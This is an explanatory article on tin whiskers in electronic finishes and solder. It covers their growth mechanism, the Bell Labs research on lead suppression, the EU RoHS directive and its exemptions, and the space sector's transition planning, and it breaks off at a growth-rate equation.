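# Tin whisker failures and the change to lead-free solder

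## What are tin whiskers, and how did lead come to suppress them?

Tin whiskers are hair-like single crystals of tin that grow from tin surfaces, most often the thin plating on electronic parts. They conduct electricity, so a whisker that reaches neighbouring metal can cause a short circuit. They grow on stored spares as well as on parts in use, sometimes within days of plating and sometimes only after years. Engineers have known about them since about 1950, and for roughly half a century the usual remedy was to mix a little lead into the tin. In July 2006 a European Union directive known as RoHS, for Restriction of Hazardous Substances, removed lead from most new electronics sold in Europe, and whiskers became a pressing problem again.

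### Boards, solder and finishes

Most electronic circuits sit on a circuit board, a flat sheet of insulating material that carries thin copper tracks. Solder, an alloy with a low melting point, joins the metal terminals of chips, resistors, connectors and other components to those tracks. The assembler melts it over the terminal and the copper, and when it solidifies, it holds the component in place and carries current.

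The terminals already have a metal coating, called the finish, when they reach the assembler. It is usually a few micrometres thick (a micrometre, or µm, is a thousandth of a millimetre). Component makers mostly apply it by electroplating, which means hanging the part in a bath of dissolved metal and passing a current through it. *Tin Whiskers* (Brusse, Ewell and Siplon, 2002) lists two main purposes for the finish: it protects the metal underneath from corrosion, and it helps solder bond. Tin does both well. Manufacturers used it both alloyed with 2% to 50% lead and pure, and pure tin finishes were on sale for years before any law favoured them.

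Solder and finishes both contain tin, but most harmful whiskers come from finishes. Whiskers sometimes grow from bulk tin and lead-free solder alloys, though much less often than from thin plating. *Evaluation of Environmental Tests for Tin Whisker Assessment* (Panashchenko, 2009) gives 3 to 8 µm as the plating thickness that the literature most often associates with whiskers. Plating is the more common source partly because electroplating can lock stress into the tin, especially "bright" plating, in which bath additives produce a shiny, fine-grained surface. A solder joint freezes from a liquid and starts with less stress. Plated tin also covers places that solder never touches, such as the case of a relay or the inside of a metal lid.

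### Size, shape and growth

A typical whisker is 1 to 3 µm thick, a small fraction of the width of a human hair, and up to 1 mm long. NASA's *Basic Information Regarding Tin Whiskers* describes lengths of a few millimetres as not uncommon and mentions rare cases above 10 mm. Panashchenko's thesis has photographs of one tin whisker about 0.2 µm thick and another about 70 µm thick.

Only a few researchers have measured how whisker lengths vary across a single surface, and they found a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve. Most whiskers are short and a few are very long. Only the long ones can reach a neighbouring conductor, so the average length is a poor guide to the danger. The number of whiskers also varies widely, from a handful on a whole surface to thousands per square millimetre.

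Some whiskers are straight and others have sharp kinks. Most have fine grooves along their length, like metal pushed through a rough-edged hole. Whiskers grow similarly, from the root, as tin atoms arrive at the base and push the older metal outwards. Their thickness barely changes as they lengthen. Tin surfaces also form stubby nodules, usually no more than a few tens of micrometres across, and whiskers often grow from these.

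The delay between plating and the first whisker, called the incubation time, makes experiments difficult. NASA gives a range from days to years. Panashchenko shows a whisker on tin-copper plating, photographed five hours after plating, that grew and changed direction over 19 minutes. The same thesis describes a piece of tin-plated brass kept in ordinary office storage, on which some whiskers changed noticeably between 9.5 and 11 years after the start. This makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, some researchers' suggestion that growth lasts only a few hundred days once it begins.

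Published growth rates for tin whiskers range from 0.03 to 9 mm a year. *The Continuing Dangers of Tin Whiskers and Attempts to Control Them*, by Kadesch and Brusse, describes an experiment that NASA began in December 1998 on brass strips with about 5 µm of bright tin, a combination chosen because earlier work had found it especially prone to whiskers. The researchers scratched parts of the strips with a knife to encourage growth and left the tin bare on half of each surface. After two and a half years, the needle-like whiskers on the bare halves had grown by an average of 0.13 mm a year, and the fastest by about 0.80 mm a year. A whisker would take almost eight years to cross a 1 mm gap at the average rate and about fifteen months at the fastest.

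External pressure can make whiskers grow much faster. In 1954 Fisher, Darken and Carroll squeezed tin at 52 megapascals, about 500 times atmospheric pressure, and whiskers grew by roughly a micrometre a second. Brusse and colleagues cite a whisker from that work that reached 1 mm within 16 minutes.

People often confuse whiskers with dendrites, which also short out circuits but form differently. A dendrite needs moisture and an electric field. The moisture dissolves metal from one conductor, and the field carries the metal ions towards another, where they settle in a flat, fern-like pattern along the surface. A whisker stands up from the surface and needs neither moisture nor a field, so keeping a board dry and switched off prevents dendrites but doesn't reliably prevent whiskers.

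Panashchenko describes other whisker look-alikes that a failure investigator has to rule out. Withdrawing a soldering iron too slowly can leave a smooth, tapering spike, which does not grow. Hot solder on copper can form hollow six-sided tubes of Cu6Sn5, an intermetallic compound of copper and tin, and these tubes occasionally stick out of a joint.

### Cadmium, Bell Laboratories and Arnold

The first documented whiskers were cadmium rather than tin. In 1946 Howard Cobb of the Aircraft Radio Corporation published an account of needle-like crystals on the plates of radio capacitors, where they grew long enough to short adjacent plates. He described the crystals as lengthening with time, about a micrometre across, electrically conductive and extremely tough, and this description has held up well.

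Two years later the Bell telephone company had failures in its channel filters, which separated the frequency bands of several calls sharing one line. Cadmium whiskers were again the cause, and Bell Laboratories started a long series of studies. Compton and others at Bell published early results in 1951. They had varied the metal under the plating, the make-up of the plating bath, the thickness of the deposit, contamination and the storage environment. They also found whiskers on zinc, tin, silver and an aluminium casting alloy. The whiskers on tin were bad news for much of the electronics industry, which was switching from cadmium to tin to solve the problem.

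S. M. Arnold, one of the Bell researchers, continued to study whiskers into the 1960s. Arnold and S. E. Koonce noticed that the tip of a whisker kept its shape as the whisker got longer. In *A Mechanism for Hillock Formation over Electrodeposited Thin Tin Films*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues count this among the landmark early results because it showed that whiskers grow from the base. In 1956 Arnold reported whiskers growing in vacuum, under oil and at temperatures down to −40 °C, with the most growth at about 52 °C. If whiskers could grow under all those conditions, no choice of storage or packaging would prevent them, so the remedy had to be in the metal.

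Arnold reported at an electrical components conference in 1959 that tin plated together with lead rarely grew whiskers unless it was squeezed hard. A 1966 paper, *Repressing the Growth of Tin Whiskers*, examined how other elements, including antimony, cobalt and copper, affected whisker growth, but lead became the standard remedy.

Whiskers can take years to appear, so a short experiment cannot distinguish an alloy that prevents them from one that delays them. Bell's programme was barely a decade old in 1959, so Arnold's result rested on at most about a decade of observation. A 1974 paper by S. C. Britton of the Tin Research Institute, listed in NASA's *Tin Whisker Literature References*, filled some of this gap. It covers twenty years of observation, and Britton too recommended tin-lead.

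Other researchers tried to provoke whiskers on different coatings. In 1964 Pitt and Henning clamped copper and steel samples that had been dipped in molten tin or in an equal mixture of tin and lead. Both coatings grew whiskers under the clamps, but the number fell as the lead content rose. In 1990 Cunningham and Donahue of the defence contractor Raytheon put plated films under mechanical stress at raised temperatures. A coating of 60% tin and 40% lead that had been melted after plating grew the fewest whiskers. Because these experiments used much more lead than most later specifications demanded, they are stronger evidence for Arnold's finding that lead suppresses whiskers than for any particular minimum lead content.

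The recommendation took decades to become a firm rule. In the mid-1970s B. D. Dunn of the European Space Agency urged designers to keep pure tin off spacecraft. Kadesch and Brusse date the American military's prohibition of pure tin finishes to the 1990s, more than thirty years after Arnold's paper, and even then some component specifications allowed pure tin.

### How much lead is enough?

Sources differ on how much lead tin needs to suppress whiskers. Kadesch and Brusse mention studies in which 0.9% lead by weight kept whiskers small and slow-growing enough to be safe for the circuits of the time. Panashchenko takes a minimum of 1% from the Bell work, and Britton also thought 1% sufficient. Cheng and colleagues, citing Arnold's 1959 paper, give the remedy as 3% to 10%. NASA considers alloys with at least 3% lead acceptable, and many specifications set the same minimum.

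The 1% and 3–10% figures both trace back to the same research programme. Brusse and colleagues say that the amount needed depends on the alloying metal and on the stresses the finish will meet later, which suggests that no single figure could cover every part. The figures should not be read as a sharp threshold at which growth stops.

Given that uncertainty, picking the highest of the common minimums was sensible. Britton had already advised choosing a plating process that deposits more lead than the 1% that seemed to be enough. A higher average lead content also leaves a margin for areas with less lead, since an alloy may not be uniform. Brusse and colleagues describe military-grade capacitors with an end coating of 90% tin. Whiskers grew from tin-rich areas of the coating and caused short circuits in production lots that lacked a spacer.

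There was probably also a practical reason for choosing 3%. NASA knew of several deliveries in which suppliers sent pure tin even though the purchase order forbade it. A buyer who has to check for this can distinguish 3% lead from none more easily than 0.9% from none. While lead was legal, the extra 2% or so cost very little.

Tin-lead can still grow whiskers when it contains more than 3% lead. Panashchenko lists conditions in which researchers have grown them: high mechanical stress, very high current densities (10,000 amperes per square centimetre or more), repeated heating and cooling, and warm, humid storage. Some of these whiskers contain visible amounts of both metals. Tin-lead growths are generally smaller than those from pure tin. Brusse and colleagues describe most of them as sparse nodules that rarely exceed 10 µm, except those formed under strong external pressure. NASA gives a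 higher limit, generally less than 50 µm.

The safety of tin-lead always depended partly on how far apart the conductors were. A 50 µm whisker is harmless on older boards, where gaps of half a millimetre or more were common. By 1999, though, some very fine circuits had gaps of 20 µm or less between neighbouring conductors, which such a whisker could bridge.

### What else lead was doing

Solder contained lead long before anyone worried about whiskers, for unrelated reasons. Pure tin melts at 232 °C, while the classic electronics solder, 63% tin and 37% lead, melts at 183 °C with no pasty stage between solid and liquid. Soldering at a lower temperature is gentler on components and boards. Lead also lowers the surface tension of molten tin, which helps the solder spread over copper and cling to it (engineers call this wetting), and lead is much cheaper than tin.

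Whisker suppression takes years to check and leaves nothing to see when it works, whereas an engineer can check a melting point or the spread of a drop of solder in an afternoon. A component maker could choose a tin-lead finish because it soldered well, and be protected from whiskers without ever having heard of them. This seems to have happened often, since NASA remarked as the European deadline approached that many electronics manufacturers had never heard of tin whiskers.

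Solder was more than a third lead, while a finish needed only about 3% lead in a layer a few micrometres thick. So the lead that suppressed the most dangerous whiskers was probably a small part of the lead in a typical product.

### The state of knowledge around 2000

By the end of the 1990s, researchers agreed on what tin whiskers are and on many of the conditions they don't need to grow. NASA's *Tin Whiskers*, a slide presentation from October 1998, describes single crystals that grow spontaneously from plated tin, in air or in vacuum, without an electric field. Most specialists also thought that whiskers relieve stress in the tin, and nobody seriously disputed that lead helps suppress them.

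Years later, NASA still called the reasons lead suppresses whiskers "somewhat of a mystery." The 1998 slides also listed growth rates as unknown, since a whisker might start growing soon after plating or not for years.

The literature was large by then. NASA's bibliography lists about a hundred outside publications from before 2000 on whiskers and related subjects. But researchers still disagreed, for example about the effect of temperature. Many authors gave 50 °C as the best temperature for growing whiskers, and Panashchenko traced all these claims, directly or indirectly, to two of Arnold's papers from the 1950s. Kadesch and Brusse found the opposite when they compared their own strips after two years. Tin plated directly onto brass had about 50 whiskers per square millimetre at room temperature, typically 0.9 mm long, and about 18 at 50 °C, typically 0.02 mm long. Kadesch and Brusse suspected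 that an unrecognised factor varied between laboratories.

That left manufacturers poorly placed to do without lead. Pure tin was the cheap substitute and suited existing assembly lines. Some suppliers were already advertising versions of it as whisker-free, but no accepted test could show whether they were right.

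## What did the law require, and how did it reach equipment it did not cover?

Directive 2002/95/EC, the first RoHS directive, became law on 13 February 2003 and applied to new products from 1 July 2006. It did not cover military, medical or space equipment, whose makers had the most reason to fear whiskers. Those makers still lost much of their supply of tin-lead parts, because component manufacturers changed their finishes for all their customers.

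### What the directive required

The RoHS directive was meant to reduce the harm from electronic waste, and it does not mention whiskers. *The United Kingdom Ministry of Defence and the European Union's electrical and electronic equipment directives* (Powell-Turner, Antill and Fisher, 2016) describes the problem. Consumers kept a computer for about four years in the mid-1990s and about two by the early 2000s, and uncontrolled burning and dismantling at scrapyards in Ghana, China and India released toxic substances. A companion directive, known as WEEE, made producers contribute to collecting and recycling old equipment, but legislators thought this was not enough. According to the RoHS preamble, they expected much of the waste to keep entering ordinary disposal routes, and they thought lead and the other listed substances would probably pose risks even in equipment that recyclers handled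 separately. They considered replacing the substances with safer ones the most effective remedy.

Besides lead, the list contained mercury, cadmium, hexavalent chromium and two families of flame retardant. The original text completely banned all six from new equipment, which was virtually impossible in practice. In 2005 the European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore set a maximum for lead of 0.1% by weight in each homogeneous material. A material is homogeneous if cutting, crushing, grinding or other mechanical means cannot separate it into different materials.

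Under that definition, the plating on a terminal counts as a separate material, however thin it is. A finish with 3% lead has thirty times the permitted 0.1%, and even the 0.9% that some early studies found adequate against whiskers is nine times the limit. Applying the limit to the average over the whole component would have been far more lenient. *Adaptation to scientific and technical progress under Directive 2002/95/EC* (Gensch, Zangl and colleagues, 2009), an evaluation of exemptions for the Commission, gives the lead content of a typical component as 0.1 to 1 mg, which is at most 0.1% of a component weighing one gram.

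The directive applied to household appliances, computers, telephones, televisions, lighting, tools, toys and vending machines. It did not cover medical devices, monitoring and control instruments, or spare parts for equipment already on the market before July 2006. The Commission also treated military equipment as outside its scope, based on a treaty article that lets member states protect their essential security interests.

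In 2011 the EU replaced the directive with Directive 2011/65/EU, which kept the limit for lead, brought in medical devices and monitoring instruments in stages, and now restricts ten substances instead of six. It expressly excludes military equipment, equipment designed for launch into space, and active implantable medical devices such as pacemakers.

### How exemptions work

An exclusion takes a whole category of equipment out of the law's scope. An exemption lets makers of covered equipment keep using a restricted substance for one named purpose, usually until a set date.

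According to Öko-Institut's *Adaptation to scientific and technical progress under the RoHS Directive*, the 2002 directive allowed exemptions if replacing the substance was technically impracticable, or if the replacement was likely to do more harm than good to health, the environment or consumer safety. Under the 2011 directive, an applicant can also argue that the substitute's reliability is not assured.

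The ground for exemption added in 2011 matters for whiskers because they may cause failures years after sale. A tin finish solders well and works when new, so replacing tin-lead is clearly practicable. Before 2011, no ground directly covered doubts about later failures. The closest required an applicant to show that the failures would endanger people or the environment more than the lead did.

The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive amending Directive 2011/65/EU* (2025) describes the current procedure for exemptions. A company or trade association applies and must prove that its case meets one of the grounds for an exemption. The Commission hires consultants to assess the technical claims and consult the public, then consults experts from the member states. If it agrees, it adds the use to a list annexed to the directive. Anyone who wants to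 renew an exemption must apply at least 18 months before it expires, and the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides. If the Commission refuses, manufacturers get a further 12 to 18 months to adapt.

The rule about pending applications can keep an exemption in force long after its expiry date. The exemption for high-melting solders, which contain at least 85% lead, was due to end for most equipment in July 2021. Manufacturers applied to renew it in January 2020, and the Commission did not decide until September 2025. These solders melt above 260 °C, so a joint inside a component stays solid while an assembler solders the component to a board. They account for thousands of tonnes of lead a year, and the Commission thinks the exemption is probably among those that use the most lead. The Commission also says in its memorandum that manufacturers often rely on the exemption without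 any discernible technical need.

The European Commission's published decision, *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/1802* (2025), splits the exemption into seven narrower entries. They include solder that attaches chips inside power components, seals between ceramic packages and metal cases, connections in oven lamps, and audio transducers that run above 200 °C. The old general entry expires on 30 June 2027 and the seven new ones on 31 December 2027. Under the 18-month rule, requests to renew the new entries were due by the end of June 2026. The new entries do not restore the old protection against whiskers, because a finish that is mostly tin contains far less than 85% lead.

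### What regulators heard about whiskers

Before the ban began, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard raised the problem of whiskers with the Commission and asked it to exempt lead in the finishes of fine-pitch components. According to the U.S. Commercial Service, the request was part of a consultation that closed on 11 February 2005. The request covered components, other than connectors, with a pitch of 0.65 mm or less. Pitch is the distance from the centre of one terminal to the centre of the next. The gap between terminals is narrower than the pitch, so a whisker of ordinary length can cross it.

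Two German research bodies, Öko-Institut and Fraunhofer IZM, evaluated the request and recommended granting it in 2006. A committee of member-state representatives then voted for it along with five other exemptions, the trade publication I-Connect007 reported. Regulators had accepted the whisker argument for the parts with the smallest gaps for a whisker to bridge. Whiskers could still bridge gaps in some parts outside the cut-off, because they commonly reach 1 mm and sometimes grow longer.

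The exemption came up for review in 2008, and Hewlett-Packard and the trade association EICTA asked to keep it. By then most fine-pitch components shipped to Europe had lead-free finishes, but these had been in broad use for only about two years, and the applicants did not expect whiskers to appear that soon in most products. They argued that nobody understood whisker growth well enough to assess the risk with confidence, and that makers of long-lived and mission-critical products needed at least 7 to 10 years of field experience. They said the exemption would serve as a "safety net" until then and would add very little lead to European products, because hardly anyone still needed it.

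Gensch and colleagues used that last point to argue against the applicants. They argued that if lead-free parts were on general sale and in wide use, replacing lead was practicable and the directive gave no basis for a general exemption. They also read the directive as not allowing the Commission to keep one available for whisker problems that might occur years later. They added that lead-free fine-pitch parts had been available since early 2004 and that nobody had reported whisker problems with them.

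This seems to be a correct reading of the 2002 directive, but the lack of reports was weak evidence about whiskers. None of these parts had been on sale for more than five years, most had been in use for less, and whiskers can take years just to start growing. A lack of failures in office computers would also be a poor guide to instruments that stay in service for decades.

The evaluators accepted that nobody could rule out whisker problems in long-lived, safety-critical equipment, and they wanted such equipment to keep tin-lead finishes until there was more experience. To allow this, they relied on a separate exemption for solder in servers, data storage and telecommunications networks. Because a finish melts during soldering and becomes part of the joint, they reasoned that permission to use lead in the solder also covered the finish. This classification was legally convenient, but solder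 often leaves part of a terminal uncovered, and whiskers can grow from there.

For everything else, they recommended that the fine-pitch exemption expire on 30 June 2010. The Commission ended it on 24 September 2010, but the list annexed to the 2011 directive still allows the exempted finishes in spare parts for equipment placed on the market before that date.

The Test & Measurement Coalition, an industry group for makers of measuring instruments, had also raised the subject in a 2006 submission, cited in *Study on RoHS and WEEE Directives* (Bogaert, Van Acoleyen et al., 2008), a report for the Commission. Instruments typically last 7 to 30 years, but the coalition pointed out that no sound study could predict the reliability of lead-free assemblies 8 to 12 years ahead, while some showed that whiskers could grow well within that time. Also in 2006, ERA Technology, a consultancy working for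 the Commission, concluded that the directive could cover medical devices and instruments if manufacturers had enough time to comply. It added that early inclusion would require many exemptions to keep equipment safe and working.

The Commission knew about whiskers by the time the ban started. It responded mainly by allowing extra time and granting narrow exemptions to keep using lead, but an exemption was useful only if someone still sold parts containing lead.

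### How the ban reached excluded equipment

Many electronic components are standard products sold to many industries. The same type of capacitor might go into a games console, a hospital monitor or a radar set, and the console makers buy far more of them. Bogaert and colleagues note that the vast majority of electronic equipment fell within the directive's categories. Once the makers of that equipment needed lead-free parts by a fixed date, many component suppliers converted their production to tin rather than run a separate tin-lead process for the few remaining buyers.

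This gradually affected buyers the law did not cover. Suppliers sent out last-time-buy notices, which give customers a final chance to order a part before production stops. Some medical manufacturers bought several years' supply, while others had to redesign circuit boards that were incompatible with the new parts. Prices for the remaining leaded versions began to rise, and some suppliers stopped accepting returns or cancellations. *RoHS Conversion for Medical Devices*, a 2008 trade article in Circuits Assembly, warned that scarcity could drive medical companies to buy from brokers. Doing so carries risks, including counterfeit parts, which Bogaert and colleagues also mention.

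The worst change for whisker risk was that some suppliers switched a component from tin-lead to pure tin but kept the same part number, which buyers could easily miss. An equipment maker could reorder a part it had used for years, receive the pure tin version and build it into a product, believing it contained lead. NASA found that suppliers had occasionally delivered pure tin contrary to orders before the ban, but now the substitution could result from a routine catalogue change. Companies had to spend more on checking stock and testing equipment.

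Bogaert and colleagues asked companies whether they had had trouble getting parts for products outside the directive. Eight of the 13 that answered said yes. The sample is tiny, and companies with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Bogaert and colleagues could not quantify the difficulties, but respondents named power supplies, transducers and specialised components as hard to find, and one reported reliability problems with parts that suppliers had modified to comply. Asked separately, 12 of 16 companies said they had not split their product lines to suit the different requirements of the sectors they supplied.

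Smaller customers, such as instrument makers, had little influence over how components were plated. Instrument makers buy 60% to 80% of their components off the shelf, and on average they sell about 350 units of each product a year in the EU. Orders that small are unlikely to persuade a component manufacturer to keep a separate plating process running.

American defence policy, rather than European law, had made defence companies more dependent on commercial parts. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, issued a memorandum on specifications and standards. *How the Risk of Tin Whiskers Affects Design Decisions* (Pecht, Osterman and colleagues, 2025) traces a growing push to use commercial off-the-shelf components in military systems to this memorandum. Such components were cheaper, but their finishes followed the commercial market. When that market moved to tin, the military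 had probably already given up some of the buying power it would have needed to insist on tin-lead.

Pecht and colleagues estimate that manufacturers now plate fewer than 2% of electronic components with lead-based finishes, though they admit an exact percentage is difficult to give and do not explain how they reached theirs. Few high-quality, high-volume contract manufacturers still offer tin-lead soldering, and those that do usually charge considerably more. Aerospace and defence standards can still prohibit lead-free finishes on the most critical equipment, but Pecht and colleagues say many programmes obtain waivers.

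Exclusion from RoHS still has some value because it lets a manufacturer use tin-lead solder and any leaded parts it can find. But most whiskers start in the finish, which is usually already on the parts when the manufacturer buys them.

### The space sector's plans

European space standards prohibit pure tin, and satellites cannot return for repair. In June 2026, *Impact of Evolving EU REACH Regulation on the European Space Sector* (Janik, 2026) confirmed on behalf of the European Space Agency that the sector still relies on its exclusion from RoHS. The solder in a satellite contains only one to a few kilograms of lead, according to ASD-Eurospace's *Prioritisation Public Consultation on Socio-Economic Impacts* (2022), a submission from the European space industry.

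Space companies nevertheless started to plan for working without lead. According to LETTERSS, an EU-funded research project on the transition, they had known since 2006 that tin-lead solder might one day go out of production. But for twelve years their efforts were uncoordinated and underfunded, and many companies waited for someone else to solve the problem.

A different law, the EU's general chemicals regulation REACH, made the matter urgent. It has no blanket exclusion for space hardware. In June 2018 lead joined the list of candidates for authorisation because it is toxic for reproduction. If a substance is subject to authorisation, nobody may use it after a cut-off date without permission for the particular use. In 2022 the European Chemicals Agency moved to recommend lead for authorisation, the first metal it had intended to propose. Eurospace's *ECHA intention to propose lead metal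 for REACH Authorisation* gave 2028 as a possible worst-case cut-off.

That left little time by the industry's standards. Janik says that engineers needed 18 years to select and fully qualify the materials and processes for BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury. Space agencies and companies set up a joint task force in 2018, which issued a roadmap for the change to lead-free electronics in April 2020. The roadmap found no risk within five years from either regulation or a shortage of tin-lead solder, according to LFTWG (2022), the working group that now follows its progress. Even so, *Pb-free Transition for the European Space Sector* (Coello-Vera and Corocher) described a consensus that the sector could no longer avoid planning a managed transition, partly because space companies were already having to use parts with lead-free finishes. CORDIS, the EU's database of research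 projects, lists this as a motive for the LETTERSS project.

The project began in January 2024 with €2.7 million and is due to finish at the end of December 2026. Its partners are testing two lead-free solders for space use. One is SAC305, a widely used alloy of tin, silver and copper that melts at about 217–220 °C. The other contains bismuth and melts at about 140 °C, which puts less thermal stress on components and makes repairs easier. During a gradual transition, however, a little tin-lead left on a terminal could weaken the joint, because bismuth and lead can form a mixture that melts at only 96 °C.

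Meanwhile, the legal threat has receded. In June 2024 the Commission said that it did not intend to put lead on the authorisation list, and Janik reported two years later that this had not changed. REACH can also control a substance through a restriction, which bans or limits specified uses. Eurospace's *Space Restrictions Task Force absorbs Lead metal and Chromates Task Forces* says that lead is heading towards restriction, and in February 2026 the industry merged its lead task force into the group that deals with restrictions. LETTERSS mentions a possible update to the existing REACH restriction on lead as an indirect risk for space companies. For now they may still use lead in spacecraft, and Janik describes its status under REACH as stable.

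The remaining pressure on the space sector is commercial. LETTERSS describes the regulatory pressure as having "all but vanished" but asks whether tin-lead solder paste will become unavailable. It advises manufacturers to analyse the risks and benefits carefully before they give up tin-lead assembly. Specialists disagree about whether one of those risks, whisker growth, is acceptable. The project team thinks the dispute persists because nobody knows the activation energies of whisker growth, the energy barriers that determine how much faster whiskers grow when the metal is warmer. Without these values, engineers cannot design a short test that predicts whisker growth over years in orbit.

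## Why does tin grow whiskers?

Most researchers think whiskers grow because the tin is under compressive stress, meaning that the layer is squeezed along its length and breadth. Plated tin consists of many small crystals, called grains. Under stress, tin atoms move along the boundaries between grains towards places where the pressure is lower, such as where a grain near the surface has given way before its neighbours. Atoms gather at the base of this grain and push it up through the thin skin of oxide that covers tin in air. The grain becomes a whisker, which grows from its base for as long as the stress lasts and atoms keep arriving.

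Rival explanations involve electric fields or corrosion, for example, but none has comparable experimental support. Researchers have measured the stress, watched whiskers appear as it built up, and stopped their growth by removing it.

### Where the stress comes from

*Sn Whisker Growth During Mechanical Loading and Unloading* (Jagtap, Jain and colleagues, 2022) lists five sources of compressive stress in tin. Electroplating can leave stress in the tin layer. Heating and cooling add more, because tin and the material beneath it expand by different amounts. Oxidation can also put the tin under stress. A bent terminal, a tight screw or a connector that grips a contact presses on the tin directly. Stress also comes from the intermetallic compound Cu6Sn5, which forms slowly at room temperature where tin touches copper.

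Some of these sources of stress last much longer than others. Tin under stress gradually changes shape, a process called creep, which soon relieves the stress from plating, oxidation or a single temperature change. A screw can keep pressing on the tin for years. The reaction with copper keeps generating stress until the copper or the tin runs out, which is why most research has concentrated on it and why some manufacturers put nickel between the two metals. Equipment that warms and cools every day presumably renews its thermal stress each time.

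It isn't obvious that the reaction should squeeze anything, because the compound takes up less space than the metals that form it. Five moles of tin fill about 81 cubic centimetres and six moles of copper about 43. They combine into one mole of Cu6Sn5, which fills about 118 cubic centimetres, about 5% less than the two metals did separately. In *Whisker and Hillock formation on Sn, Sn–Cu and Sn–Pb electrodeposits* (2005), Boettinger, Johnson and colleagues assumed a slightly different composition for the compound and calculated a shrinkage of 5.6%.

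The tin comes under pressure because of where the compound forms. Copper atoms move through the compound more readily than tin atoms do, so the compound grows mainly into the tin layer. There, 81 cubic centimetres of tin become 118 cubic centimetres of compound, an increase of roughly 45%, while the copper loses volume on its side. Because the tin layer is stuck to the copper, it can't spread sideways, and the incoming copper squeezes the tin that hasn't yet reacted.

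In 1998 B.-Z. Lee and D. N. Lee measured this stress in tin plated on copper by how much it bent the strip under the tin. According to Cheng and colleagues, the fresh tin was under a tensile (stretching) stress of 11 megapascals (MPa). After about five days in storage, it was under a compressive stress of 8 MPa, about 80 times atmospheric pressure. That is small for a metal and shortens tin elastically by only about one part in 10,000. Whiskers still grew, about 60 per square millimetre on layers 1 µm thick and about 20 on layers 4.5 µm thick.

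Boettinger and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, doubted that the intermetallic was the main cause. They plated thin bronze strips and measured the bend within 15 minutes, when the intermetallic could be no more than 20 nanometres thick. A 16 µm layer of pure tin was already under a compressive stress of 15.5 MPa, which must have come from the plating itself. They estimated that the intermetallic later added about as much stress again. Lee and Lee's tin had started in tension, so the stress left by plating seems to depend heavily on the bath and the conditions. Some new finishes can therefore be much closer to growing whiskers than others, and nobody can tell which by looking at them.

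### Measuring stress, intermetallic and whiskers together

Studies of whiskers are hard to compare because laboratories use different baths, thicknesses and base metals. Jadhav, Buchovecky and colleagues at Brown University dealt with this in *Understanding the Correlation Between Intermetallic Growth, Stress Evolution, and Sn Whisker Nucleation* (2010) by measuring everything on matching samples. They coated silicon wafers with 600 nanometres of copper, then plated tin on top in three thicknesses (1.45, 2.9 and 5.8 µm), making eight identical samples of each.

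The researchers filmed one sample from each set under slanting light, which makes anything that sticks out of the surface show up as a bright spot. At intervals over five days they took another sample and dissolved its unreacted tin in an acid that barely touches the intermetallic. They used the loss of weight to work out how much tin had not yet reacted, and the change in the wafer's curvature, measured with laser beams, to work out how much stress the tin had been under. On video they couldn't tell whiskers from hillocks, the short, broad mounds that also grow on tin. When they checked with an electron microscope, they found that slightly more than half of the spots were hillocks.

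In all three sets the tin started in tension and went into compression, and then the stress levelled off. Very little grew for the first 10 to 15 hours. Then, at about the time the stress levelled off, the number of spots rose quickly. So, at least in these samples, the incubation time was the time the stress took to build up and spread through the layer.

The amount of intermetallic predicted the stress poorly. The thickest layers formed the most intermetallic but had the lowest stress and the fewest whiskers and hillocks per square millimetre. They also had larger grains, which probably relieve stress more easily. However, a larger share of their grains produced a whisker or hillock, about one in 1,250 compared with one in 2,225 in the thinner layers. Chason, Jadhav and Pei, members of the group, later found more whiskers per unit area on coatings with more stress from the intermetallic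 (*Effect of Layer Properties on Stress Evolution, Intermetallic Volume, and Density*, 2011).

The stress stopped rising while the intermetallic went on growing, so something was relieving the stress as fast as the reaction produced it. Nearly all the relief came from the tin itself, which was deforming and slightly thickening. The whiskers were much too small to account for it. Jadhav and colleagues calculated that every whisker on the thinnest layer would have had to be more than 350 µm long to make room for the new intermetallic. On other samples, the whiskers' total volume after 21 days was about a five-hundredth of the volume of intermetallic that forms in a comparable time.

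Whiskers relieve stress in the tin immediately around them, but they are a minor by-product of stress relief in the layer as a whole. A surface that has already grown whiskers can still grow more.

The group also simulated a layer of six-sided grains, 1.5 µm thick, with intermetallic swelling at the bottom. Each grain deformed permanently once the stress reached 14.5 MPa. When atoms could not move along the grain boundaries, the stress stayed close to the intermetallic and almost none reached the upper half of the layer. When atoms could move, the stress spread through the whole thickness and levelled off at about 12 MPa, which agreed well with the measurements on the thinnest layer. The simulation predicted nearly the same stress for layers from 1.5 to 9 µm thick, but the real thick layers had less.

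### How the atoms reach the whisker

A whisker 1 mm long and 2 µm thick contains about 3,100 cubic micrometres of tin, as much as a patch about 32 µm square in a layer 3 µm thick. The tin directly beneath the whisker is only about 9 cubic micrometres, or 0.3% of the whisker's volume. Since the layer around a whisker shows no obvious thinning, the atoms must come from an area wider than that patch.

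Atoms can travel far through solid tin at room temperature because the metal is relatively close to melting. How easily atoms move through a metal depends largely on its temperature as a fraction of its melting point, both measured from absolute zero. Tin melts at 232 °C, or 505 kelvin, and room temperature is about 298 kelvin, or about 60% of that. Copper would have to be at about 530 °C to be equally close to melting.

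At this temperature the atoms move mostly along grain boundaries, where neighbouring crystals fit together badly and leave atoms more room. T. A. Woodrow demonstrated this movement in 2006 with two isotopes of tin, which differ in weight but behave alike chemically. Woodrow plated a patch of brass with tin-118 and then plated tin-120 over a larger area that included the patch. According to Cheng and colleagues, whiskers that grew outside the original patch contained tin-118 atoms, which had moved there sideways from the patch.

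The isotopes prove that the tin travelled but not which route it took, and researchers interpret the route differently. Woodrow concluded that the atoms had moved along the underside of the tin, where it meets the other metal, because almost all the grain boundaries in the layer were upright. Jadhav and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that atoms move along the boundaries between tin grains. Upright boundaries form a continuous network, like the walls of a honeycomb, so atoms could also travel sideways along them.

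Another experiment from Brown, described in Chason (2010), supports the same conclusion. Copper covered only half of a tin layer, so intermetallic could form only near the copper. Whiskers appeared farther from the copper than the intermetallic did. The stress had evidently spread into tin that was not reacting, so a whisker on a component may not be where the stress began.

### A growth-rate equation

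If the stress and the mobility of the atoms are known, a simple model gives the speed at which a whisker lengthens. K. N. Tu published one version in 1994, and Hutchinson and colleagues published another in 2004. Boettinger and colleagues express both in a single equation, which in terms of the size of the compressive stress is

$$v = \frac{2\,\ell\,D\,\Omega\,\sigma}{R\,T\,a^{2}\,\ln(b/a)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

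- v is the speed at which the whisker lengthens.
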